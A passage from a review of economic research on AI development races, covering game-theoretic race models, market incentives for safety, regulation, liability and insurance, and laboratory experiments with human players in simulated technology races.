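1. The last bracket is 2^1.5 − 1, or 1.828.
2. The square root of 50/25 is 1.414, and 1.414 × 1.828 is 2.586.
3. Adding 1 gives 3.586, which is 2 raised to the power 1.84.
4. Multiplying 1.84 by 12 gives about 22.1 months.

Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months, because a slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches each stage. Reaching 69 months requires cutting the share by a factor of more than 800.

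### One firm's restraint, open publication and audits

Gan calculates that if one of the three laboratories cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction when the same limit binds all three. A joint voluntary pledge works no better, because each laboratory would gain by breaking it. If the laboratories agreed on a binding limit, competition authorities might object that it was a cartel. Gan argues for distinguishing limits on the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

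Full publication works much better in this model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the contest would disappear. Each laboratory's research would also advance everyone's models, so each would have to take into account all the extra danger its research created. The laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule without being ordered to.

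In practice, publication would fall well short of that. A laboratory that published after six months would have a six-month head start, and it could withhold its best work. Foreign rivals could also use whatever it published. Today's open-weight releases are a weak version of the idea, because a developer can release a finished model and keep its research methods secret.

Audits that set no limit on speed, such as those in the White House accord of September 2026, do not remove the incentive to race. If auditors got every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, which is all they would have left. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. If audits instead made safety research more productive,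 laboratories would race harder and cancel between 26% and 34% of the benefit. Audits would still reduce the danger substantially in both cases, and they may be far easier to introduce than a near-ban on capability research.

### Hidden progress and trust

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and never see how their rivals respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is less than the firms' top speed of 1. Disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and the risk increases with the firm's distance above it. A firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

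Whether the firms race depends on how dangerous racing is. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the rate at which safety advances, they can't sustain a slower pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, non-stop racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can advance only as fast as safety does. Between these values either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If g rises to 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to make restraint worthwhile. Faster safety research therefore makes a slower pace easier to sustain, in addition to reducing the hazard directly.

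Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not discover for months that a firm has broken a commitment to slow down. A firm that cheats for L months before being discovered gains a lead of L(1 − g) months of full-speed development, where g is its rival's pace as a fraction of full speed. If g is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead is three months. When the danger is moderate, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten it.

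This result is compatible with the earlier finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous, because the two concern different kinds of knowledge. Learning that a rival is close behind tempts a firm to cut corners, while seeing that a rival has slowed down makes it safer for the firm to slow down too.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that can permanently stop developing AI. It shows that if each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop before a calculable limit. A monopolist would also take some risk before stopping, and in several versions of the model it stops almost as late as two rivals do. Under those conditions, replacing two firms with one improves safety only slightly.

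Firms may race until disaster is certain if they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Better monitoring can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm is tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Their remarks fit a race in which the firms want to stop but can't rely on each other to do the same.

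### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this, arguing that a developer would rather not build an AI that is likely enough to escape control, even when its rival has stopped.

Suppose two firms are racing to build advanced AI. Each gets a payoff of 10 if it wins, −10 if it loses, and −90 if the winner loses control of its AI, which has a 20% chance of happening. If its rival pauses, a firm can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 from building and 0 from pausing. If its rival builds, it can expect −26 from pausing and −18 from building, since it is equally likely to win or lose the race and those payoffs cancel out. Each firm therefore does best by doing what the other does.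 Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone.

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. This threshold is 50% if W and D are equal, and 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. A 10% risk is enough for a stag hunt only if they think disaster is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good. Someone who expects the winner to control the future might put W much higher, which would raise the threshold.

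A stag hunt is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma because an agreement needs only assurance, not punishment. That assurance is still hard to provide. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the essay quotes, thinks any agreement would be very unstable because a few months' lead could be decisive and breaking out would be easy. RAND, an American research organisation that modelled the race between states, also expects incentives to keep favouring acceleration. But calling the race a prisoner's dilemma assumes, without argument, that the danger is small. Fudenberg and Koh's results support the essay on this point, since the firms in their model can also sustain restraint once the hazard is high enough.

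### How well the assumptions match the industry

All these models give a large prize to whoever arrives first. In the actual market, three firms sell similar products, and a lead in quality lasts a few months. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half, and everything else stays the same, the laboratories in Gan's model spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and the chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 49%. *Against Racing to AGI*, which is mainly about states, questions whether winning would allow complete domination of the losers, but firms that believe in such a prize will race for it even if it doesn't exist.

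In most of the models, a catastrophe would also ruin every firm, which gives even a selfish firm some reason to be careful. Many possible harms would not affect every firm in this way. If criminals use an AI system to defraud pensioners, the developer may lose nothing, and it would then take even less of the harm into account than the economic models imply. Bengio and colleagues point out that firms have less incentive to prevent harms that are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. By contrast, an accident that ruined only the firm responsible would give that firm a stronger reason for care than a shared catastrophe does, because it would bear the whole loss and its rivals would bear none.

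Slowing development reduces danger only if people learn something in the meantime. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this by letting players wait until they understand the technology better. In Gan's model, each month of safety research makes later systems less dangerous, at a rate chosen to match a forecast. If researchers learned nothing, a delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow development.

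Gan took the model's main numbers (an 18-month takeoff, a 75% chance of catastrophe and three companies) from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose a 50% research share. It would therefore be circular to cite the model as evidence that the contest is strong, or that rivalry produces an 18-month takeoff. The model is useful for comparing what laboratories do when racing with what the same laboratories would do under other rules.

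That comparison depends on the inputs. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest between laboratories can explain a 50% research share, because their impatience and the danger they ignore would already push the share above 50%. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than Gan's figure. The model also leaves out income from customers, which would give laboratories a reason to use fewer chips for research.

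More rivals generally mean more danger in the models of Armstrong and colleagues, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and Gan, although the three set up their races quite differently. The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. When Gan assumes that every added laboratory brings its own full amount of danger, each laboratory may race less hard as the number grows, but total risk still rises as the number goes from one to five.

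### If safety work also improves the product

In the models, safety work only puts a developer at a disadvantage in the race, but some safety work also makes a product better. An assistant that reliably follows instructions is less dangerous and more useful, so a developer that invests in reliability may lose little ground to its rivals, or even gain some.

In Armstrong and colleagues' original model, complete safety lowers a team's score by one point. Suppose instead that it lowers the score by only k points, because safety work also improves the product. When no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, the equilibrium level of safety becomes µ/(ken). With five teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 60% in the original model but 20% if k is 0.5. If k is 0.4 or less, all five teams choose complete safety. If safety raises the score overall, competition pushes every team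 towards it, and adding rivals does not increase the risk.

The benefit may be smaller when firms also choose their speed. A developer with more reliable models can use them to speed up its own research, and the laboratories in Gan's economic model race harder when safety research becomes more productive. The benefit also depends heavily on which dangers the safety work addresses, because testing whether a coding assistant could help somebody make a pathogen doesn't benefit the programmers who use it.

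## Economic models of safety as something customers pay for

Competition tends to make a product safer when buyers can see its failures, bear the harm themselves and can switch suppliers. But a hospital may never notice that a model misreads one scan in ten thousand, and a company that has built its software around one model may tolerate failures because switching would cost more. When a chatbot's safeguards fail to stop someone from writing scam emails, the harm falls on the recipients, so the user has no reason to complain.

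Race models mostly treat safety as something that slows a firm down. Other researchers treat it as a quality that customers pay for, and ask who has a reason to provide it.

### A developer and its competing customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer travellers' questions. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency may be fined or its reputation may suffer. The developer does not bear these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

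The decisions come in this order:

1. The developer chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the developer over its fee.
3. Each agency chooses how much safety training to add, using its own data.
4. The agencies compete for travellers.

Leaving aside the developer's fee, an agency's cost for each trip it sells is

a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β.

Here n is the developer's safety training and k is the agency's own, both counted in training examples. The constant a is the cost that training cannot remove, b measures the cost of accidents that training can prevent, and β measures how quickly those accidents become rarer with training. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects that general training is less useful to a travel agency than training on its own bookings. If ρ is 0.5, 10,000 of the developer's examples are as useful as 100 of the agency's.

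### Why competing customers pay for more safety

Suppose an agency's accident losses are $100 million divided by the number of effective training examples, and each example costs $100. The agency does best with 1,000 examples, which cost $100,000 and leave $100,000 in accident losses. Another 1,000 would cost $100,000 but reduce losses by only $50,000.

Part of what the agency gains comes from its rivals, because lower costs let it take business from them. With five agencies and a product similarity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that $4 of every $7 an agency gains from lower accident costs comes out of the other four agencies' profits. If the five chose their safety training together to maximise joint profit, they would count only the remaining $3 and use about 655 examples each. Competition therefore gives travellers a safer chatbot than a cartel would.

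But adding competitors does not necessarily make the chatbot safer. In a market of fixed size, each agency sells fewer trips as the number of agencies grows, so it gains less from making each trip cheaper. If only two agencies shared the same market, each would use about 1,210 examples instead of 1,000.

The extra safety isn't necessarily wasteful either. Tsoy calculates the level that maximises the sum of industry profit and consumer benefits, which here is about 1,035 examples, slightly more than the agencies choose. The agencies would exceed that level only if their services were more alike, with a similarity above about 0.59. Even this measure leaves out the direct harm that accidents do to travellers.

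### Why the developer may do too little

The developer can train its model once for all five agencies, which would otherwise each have to do similar work. Yet it receives only part of the value it creates, because it pays for the training before it bargains over fees. Suppose ρ is 0.5, and the developer has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription. It then provides only a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the agencies still add some training of their own. The agencies would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they cannot arrange this when each bargains with it separately.

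The shortfall often wastes money without making the chatbot less safe. If the developer's training is equivalent to 600 examples for an agency, the agency adds 400 to reach 1,000. If it is equivalent to only 300, the agency adds 700 to reach the same total. Too little training by the developer makes the final product less safe only when the agencies add none themselves, which is more likely when the developer has many customers.

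Tsoy also sketches a market with several developers. If switching between them is costly, competition lowers their fees but does not change how much they spend on safety. The model therefore gives little reason to think that three frontier developers would be more careful than one, because the competition that improves safety is between the businesses that buy AI.

### Minimum standards and liability

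A minimum standard for the agencies has no effect if they already exceed it. In the example, a requirement of 800 examples changes nothing, but a requirement of 1,500 raises an agency's combined training and accident costs from $200,000 to about $217,000. An agency that gains only $210,000 from using AI, before these costs, would then stop using it.

A safety standard for the developer leads agencies to cut their own safety training, but the total never falls. A moderate standard can raise the industry's profit, because the developer's training replaces work that every agency was repeating. A very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Fines for accidents also increase safety but reduce profit, while subsidies for safety training increase both but cost public money. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement throughout, which is optimistic about regulators.

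If the developer becomes liable for some of the accident costs that agencies already pay, only the fee changes, because the developer raises it to cover its new costs. Additional liability makes the chatbot safer if training can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it mainly makes the business less profitable and gives everyone less reason to invest.

Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. The model covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. These become predictably rarer as training data grows, and the business that uses the AI loses money when they occur. A disaster that mostly hurts people outside that business fits neither description, so the model can't show that competition would make one less likely.

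### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a less reassuring result about minimum standards. In their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI system somewhat safe. A specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer still. Revenue rises with the final level of safety, and the firms agree how to divide that revenue before either invests. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

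The table shows what their formulas give for a simple case with equal costs and an equal split of revenue.

| Rule | Safety added by the developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer contributes to safety because anything it leaves out makes the final product less safe, and a less safe product earns less. Once the law requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.49, the developer can contribute nothing and leave the specialist to provide all of it. The specialist accepts because it still makes a tiny profit. Safety falls only slightly in this example, but it falls further when the developer takes more of the revenue.

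Rules for both firms work much better. Each firm wants the other to invest more, but neither can trust a promise to do so. The law makes both promises binding, and both firms earn more than they would with no rule. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation.

Weak standards never reduce safety in Tsoy's model but can in the model of Laufer and colleagues, probably in large part because the firms settle the price at different times. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after choosing its safety training, so a customer left with more of the safety work pays less. In the other model, the developer's share is already fixed by then. A government that regulates only the businesses using AI would therefore want to know whether their contracts let developers pass safety work on to them.

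### Safety expectations and new developers

Customers and regulators often expect more of a famous company than of an unknown one. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies how this affects newcomers. In the paper's analysis, an established company and a new one each divide their training data between making a model perform well and making it safe. The two goals partly conflict, as when a cautious chatbot refuses reasonable requests. The established company has to meet a stricter safety level to avoid a scandal, so it gives up more performance.

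As a result, a newcomer can match the established company's performance with less data. Under settings based on real language models, there is a range where increasing the established company's data 16-fold increases the amount a newcomer needs only eightfold. Even if the established company had unlimited data, a newcomer could match it with a finite amount.

This advantage shrinks quickly if the newcomer must be nearly as safe. Halving the gap between the two safety requirements multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or about fifteen once the gap is small. A uniform safety law could therefore protect the leaders from competition, while a lenient one would let newcomers win customers partly by being less safe. The conflict would be milder if safety training made models more useful, or at least no less useful, as Tsoy assumes.

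### Whether a concentrated market takes more account of risk

Vipra and Korinek argue that a larger firm bears more of the damage itself, or "internalises" it. Their argument fits best where an accident would hurt the whole industry. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, compares such an accident to the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, because a similar event in AI would damage every developer's reputation. If it cost the industry $9 billion in lost sales, a developer with a third of the market would lose $3 billion, and a monopolist would lose the full $9 billion.

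If the accident also did $50 billion of damage to the public, though, the monopolist would have no more reason than the smaller firm to take that damage into account. Concentration makes a developer care about harm to the industry, which may be a small part of the total harm.

Vipra and Korinek add that a monopolist tends to sell less, which would limit any harm that grows with use. But its model could become a single point of failure. They imagine a model that misjudges demand because of gender stereotypes and leads firms across the economy to make too much of some goods and too little of others. An attacker who tampered with the monopolist's training data could also affect every product built on its model.

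A regulator could respond with strict quality standards, but Vipra and Korinek note that private monopolies have often let quality decline with the help of captured regulators. The case for concentration is therefore weakest in countries where regulators are easy to influence.

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a later version of the paper, addresses the conflict between competition and safety more directly. Publishing a model's parameters helps competitors, for instance, but would no longer be acceptable if the model posed severe risks. Korinek and Vipra write that society may have to give up some of the benefits of a competitive market if AI becomes that dangerous.

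### Whether market power pays for innovation

The legal essay *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends a limited amount of market power because it rewards innovation. The essay draws on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that firms innovate most when competition is strong enough to motivate them but still leaves them some profit. Patents work on the same principle, since an inventor who expects to be copied immediately has little reason to pay for the research.

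Goldstein and Salib think the AI market may already be close to this ideal. A few leaders earn extra profit from the best models, and cheaper followers catch up about six months later. They argue that even if AI turned out to be a natural monopoly, governments might do best to leave it alone for now.

A developer with more market power could afford to spend more on safety because its profits would be higher. Goldstein and Salib describe one future in which fierce competition leaves each of four leading developers with $10 trillion in annual revenue but a profit margin of only 1%. A voluntary safety programme costing 1% of revenue would wipe out that profit.

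But a developer that can afford safety may still have little reason to pay for it. Developers profit from improvements that customers will pay for, such as reliable code, but gain little from protecting people who aren't their customers. Faster innovation can also bring dangerous abilities sooner, which is why Vipra and Korinek list monopoly profits among the risks of concentration. Goldstein and Salib leave vertical integration out of their analysis, while Korinek and Vipra warn that it can reduce innovation by leaving fewer independent firms to try new ideas. Goldstein and Salib's essay supports a temporary lead that followers can erode, but a lasting monopoly would be much harder to defend on the same grounds.

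### Liability and insurance

Liability can make a firm pay for harm that its customers would ignore. Korinek and Vipra argue that AI services should face the same liability and licensing rules as the people they compete with, so that a business can't escape responsibility by replacing an adviser with a chatbot. Workplace rules can also discourage the staff best placed to notice a failure from acting on it. Nurses in some American hospitals can face penalties for overriding an algorithm that turns out to be right, which encourages them to follow it even when they think it is wrong.

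A firm's liability for a very large disaster is limited to what it owns. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof".

Insurance can bring some of that cost forward, since a developer that takes greater risks would pay a higher premium now. It can also make a developer careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh this carelessness. Those efforts can include inspecting the developer, making it pay part of any loss, or refusing to cover it. In other industries, some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have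 underpriced their policies to win business or settled for superficial compliance checks.

Trout proposes making insurance compulsory only for catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. A developer could not insure itself through its own subsidiary. With only a few developers in a mutual, each would have a reason to watch the others, because one firm's disaster would drain the common fund. The fund would still be too small for the worst disasters, so compulsory insurance would work better alongside safety standards than in place of them.

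Trout finds that market pressure does much more to prevent accidents that hurt a product's buyers than accidents that hurt other people. The table applies this distinction to four kinds of harm.

| Harm | Who bears most of it | Effect of competition on prevention | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to a customer | The customer and the business using the model | Should raise it | Buyers often notice the error and can switch |
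| A data breach | The business and the people whose data leaks | Should raise it, but not enough | Buyers care, but can't easily judge security beforehand and don't bear all the harm |
| Misuse against third parties, such as fraud | Strangers | Likely to lower it | Safeguards cost money and can frustrate paying customers, while victims have no supplier to leave |
| A catastrophe | The public | Likely to lower it | A careful firm may lose its lead, and no firm can pay for all the damage |

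## Experiments with people in simulated technology races

The race models assume that firms weigh their gains and losses correctly, but real people may not. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how volunteers behave in an online game about two companies competing for technological supremacy.

### How the game worked

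The researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and matched them in pairs. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, while an Unsafe player facing a Safe one earned 2.4 and left the other with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

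Unsafe choices carried a risk of a "setback", in which a player lost everything earned in the race. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, someone who chose Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40% risk. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so losers kept their earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe. The game builds on a theoretical model from *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and other researchers, in which careless developers also move faster at their own risk.

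### Two failed predictions

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their predictions that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. In the main sample of 338 people, players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. The researchers measured attitude to risk by asking each player to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70, but this choice did not predict what the player did in the race.

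After seeing the first results, the researchers added the version with a 10% maximum, in which players chose Unsafe 64% of the time. People may therefore take more chances when the risk is very low, but the comparison is unreliable. The researchers ran the three versions at different times, and South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version and only 23% in the 60% version. The difference is no longer statistically significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and risk attitude, and for the influence paired players have on each other.

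### Reactions to the other player

Among the 2,888 decisions that players made from the second round onwards, the clearest other pattern was that people tended to answer an Unsafe move with one of their own. In the fullest regression, an opponent's Unsafe move has a coefficient of 0.607 for players who had just played Safe themselves, which multiplies the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 1.8. If such a player would choose Unsafe half the time after an opponent's Safe move, they would choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

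The effect is smaller in the type of regression that the researchers had registered in advance. The coefficient is 0.282, or about 1.3 times the odds, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This regression accounts for each pair's general tendency to play Unsafe. Without that adjustment, two people who both like to play Unsafe can appear to be copying each other.

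The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but the effect is not significant without a control for the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later, though this too is only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

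All these findings are exploratory, because the researchers chose the analyses after their planned tests had failed. If a researcher tests 20 effects that don't exist, about one will pass the usual 5% standard by chance. A result with p = 0.048 could easily have arisen this way. The reaction to an opponent's move is harder to dismiss, with p = 0.002 in the fullest regression, but researchers still need to predict it in advance and test it in a new experiment.

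Even a reliable pattern would not establish that one player's move caused the other's, because players' earlier choices influenced what their opponents did. An experiment with a computer opponent that chose Safe or Unsafe at random would isolate the effect of the opponent's move. The regressions also leave most of the variation between decisions unexplained.

### A model with four strategies

To interpret these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model, in which strategies spread because people copy whoever earns more. It contains four strategies:

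- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the opponent's last move.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the opponent's last move.

The table gives a player's expected earnings in units, taking into account the prize and the risk of losing everything. The last row follows from the game's rules, and the others come from the researchers' formulas.

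| Player's strategy and opponent's strategy | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe against Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe against Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe against Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Conditionally Safe against Always Unsafe | 17 | 17 | 17 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, Always Unsafe earns more than Always Safe against either kind of opponent. At 60%, a player limited to these two strategies does best by matching the opponent, as in a stag hunt. But a single Unsafe move against an Always Safe opponent can be tempting even when the maximum risk is 90%. In a nine-round race, a player who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59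 for playing Safe throughout.

At 90%, the best response to an Unsafe opponent is to lose on purpose. A Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there, which gives up the prize but avoids any setback. This earns 17 units, compared with 7 for matching the opponent from the start. In a real race, coming second would not protect a developer from a disaster caused by the winner.

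When people in the model reliably copy the more successful strategy, Always Unsafe dominates at 10%, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. The model then predicts almost no unsafe play at 90%, but real players chose it more than half the time. To match the data, the researchers had to make copying very unreliable. With their best-fitting value, a person comparing two strategies adopts the one that earns 10 units more only about 52% of the time.

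The model is weak evidence that people used these strategies, because the researchers chose the strategies after seeing how players behaved and the fit concerns only three numbers, the median share of Unsafe choices at each risk level. The model is mainly useful for showing how copying an opponent could sustain Unsafe play among people with no particular taste for risk.

### Whether people who fall behind try harder

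Economists have run similar experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research and the first to finish wins a prize. In *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, Kassab and Xie (2025) had two players choose no, low or high effort in each round. Tied players made the most effort, leaders made less and followers made the least. In Zizzo's earlier experiment, *Racing with uncertainty* (2002), by contrast, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind.

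In *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2014) increased competition by reducing what two firms earned when their technology was equally good. Firms that were level then invested more in getting ahead. Firms that were behind invested less, according to Kassab and Xie's account of the published version.

Falling behind makes people race harder in some experiments but not in others, and the cost of catching up probably explains much of the difference. In a patent race, followers pay for extra effort and lose that money if they still finish second. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, Unsafe moves gave a higher immediate payoff and carried no risk for a player who lost, so someone with little chance of winning could choose Unsafe with almost nothing to lose. A developer that trails its rivals may be in either position, because it can try to catch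 up by buying more chips, which is expensive, or by shortening a test, which saves money.

Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research together. Players who started from equal positions were more likely to cooperate, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the end of the race. If AI developers behaved the same way, an agreement between them would be least reliable just before the most powerful systems arrived.

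### What happens with more rivals

Every race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment had two players, so it can't show whether a concentrated market is safer. The researchers list the fixed competitive structure among the experiment's limitations. Their advice to reduce competitive pressure therefore goes beyond what they tested. Other experimenters have varied the number of rivals, but in simpler contests without a choice between safe and unsafe technology.

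In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) had 192 Norwegian students compete for cash prizes over 15 rounds. Students started each round with 100 units and could bet any part of them in a lottery, with a 20% chance of receiving four times their bet and an 80% chance of losing it. Whoever ended the round with the most units won a prize. The best strategy was to bet nothing, because the other players would probably lose their bets. A student who bet less than each of three rivals had at least a 51% chance of winning.

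Students bet an average of 18 units against one rival and 37 against three. The researchers had set the prizes so that average earnings were the same in both cases, so the number of rivals probably caused the difference. When they also told students each round how many units the winner had finished with, the average bet rose to about 50. A high winning score in one round led the other players to bet more in the next. Publicity about a rival's success could have a similar effect on developers, even when the success was partly luck.

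Adding rivals does not always have this effect. In *The Effect of Competition on Risk Taking in Contests* (2018), Spadoni and Potters compared groups of two and eight players. Each player chose how many of 100 boxes to collect. Every box raised their score except one, which erased it and brought a small fine. In one version, a higher score only improved a player's chance of winning the prize. In the other, the highest score always won.

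| How the contest chose a winner | Average boxes collected, two players | Average boxes collected, eight players |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score improved the odds | 36 | 35 |
| The highest score always won | 38 | 51 |

Extra rivals led to more risk-taking only when the best performer was sure to win. The AI market so far looks more like the version in which a higher score only improves the odds, since a small lead doesn't win every customer. But some developers believe that the first to build a far more powerful system will take everything, and the number of rivals should matter more to them. The size of the prize for coming first can also affect risk-taking on its own. In an innovation contest covered in NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020), a single large prize led to riskier and more novel projects than several smaller prizes with the same total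 value. Those risks involved trying unusual ideas, which is often desirable, rather than neglecting safety.

Professional athletes also take more risks when rivals are close. In *Competition and Risk-Taking*, Gürtler, Struth and Thon (2022) studied biathlon, in which competitors alternate between skiing and shooting. Athletes with more rivals nearby skied faster before the final round of shooting, and faster skiers missed more targets. The researchers observed real races instead of assigning rivals at random, so the evidence for cause and effect is weaker than in an experiment, but the athletes had much more at stake than the students did.

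These studies give some support to the race models' prediction that more rivals mean more risk, although Spadoni and Potters' results suggest that this depends on how much the winner takes. A merger between leading AI developers might reduce three competitors to two, or two to one, but none of the studies makes either comparison.

### Private losses and inexperienced players

In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the results may not apply to accidents that also hurt rivals or the public. Players also saw their exact risk, whereas a developer has to guess how dangerous its next model is.

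The players were not executives, and they decided alone in a 20-minute session for a bonus of at most £5. They had no investors, safety staff or regulators to answer to. But experience does not necessarily make people more cautious. *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2018) compared 657 finance professionals with 432 students. Professionals who were performing badly took more risk when the researchers ranked them, even if their pay didn't depend on the ranking, while students responded to the ranking only when their pay depended on it.

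Role-playing games include more of the politics. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) relies on three facilitators' recollections of 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and AI companies. Teams often reached the most powerful form of AI at the same time, and they usually cooperated only when governments stepped in. The facilitators also recall that teams playing companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own decisions. The paper does not compare games with few firms to games with many. The game's designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which may have influenced how people played.

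## What developers spend on safety and how outside raters score them

Experimenters could count every Safe and Unsafe choice in the laboratory races, but outsiders can't do this for a real developer. They have a few disclosed figures, which cover only parts of a firm's safety work, and scores from raters who judge mostly what firms make public.

### What counts as safety spending

Spending on training that makes a model both safer and more useful is hard to classify. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. The model learns both to follow instructions better and to refuse requests for help writing a computer virus.

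Suppose a developer spends $50 million on this training, and a tenth of the comparisons involve dangerous requests. It could report $50 million of safety spending, or $5 million. It could also report nothing, if it would have done the same training just to please customers. The third approach is best for studying the effects of competition, because competition mainly threatens precautions that customers don't reward. But it is the hardest to apply, since nobody outside the firm knows whether it would have done the training anyway.

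The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, surveys firms for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It asks them to divide safety work by purpose into immediate product safety, which includes this kind of training, and longer-term research, such as studying how a model works internally.

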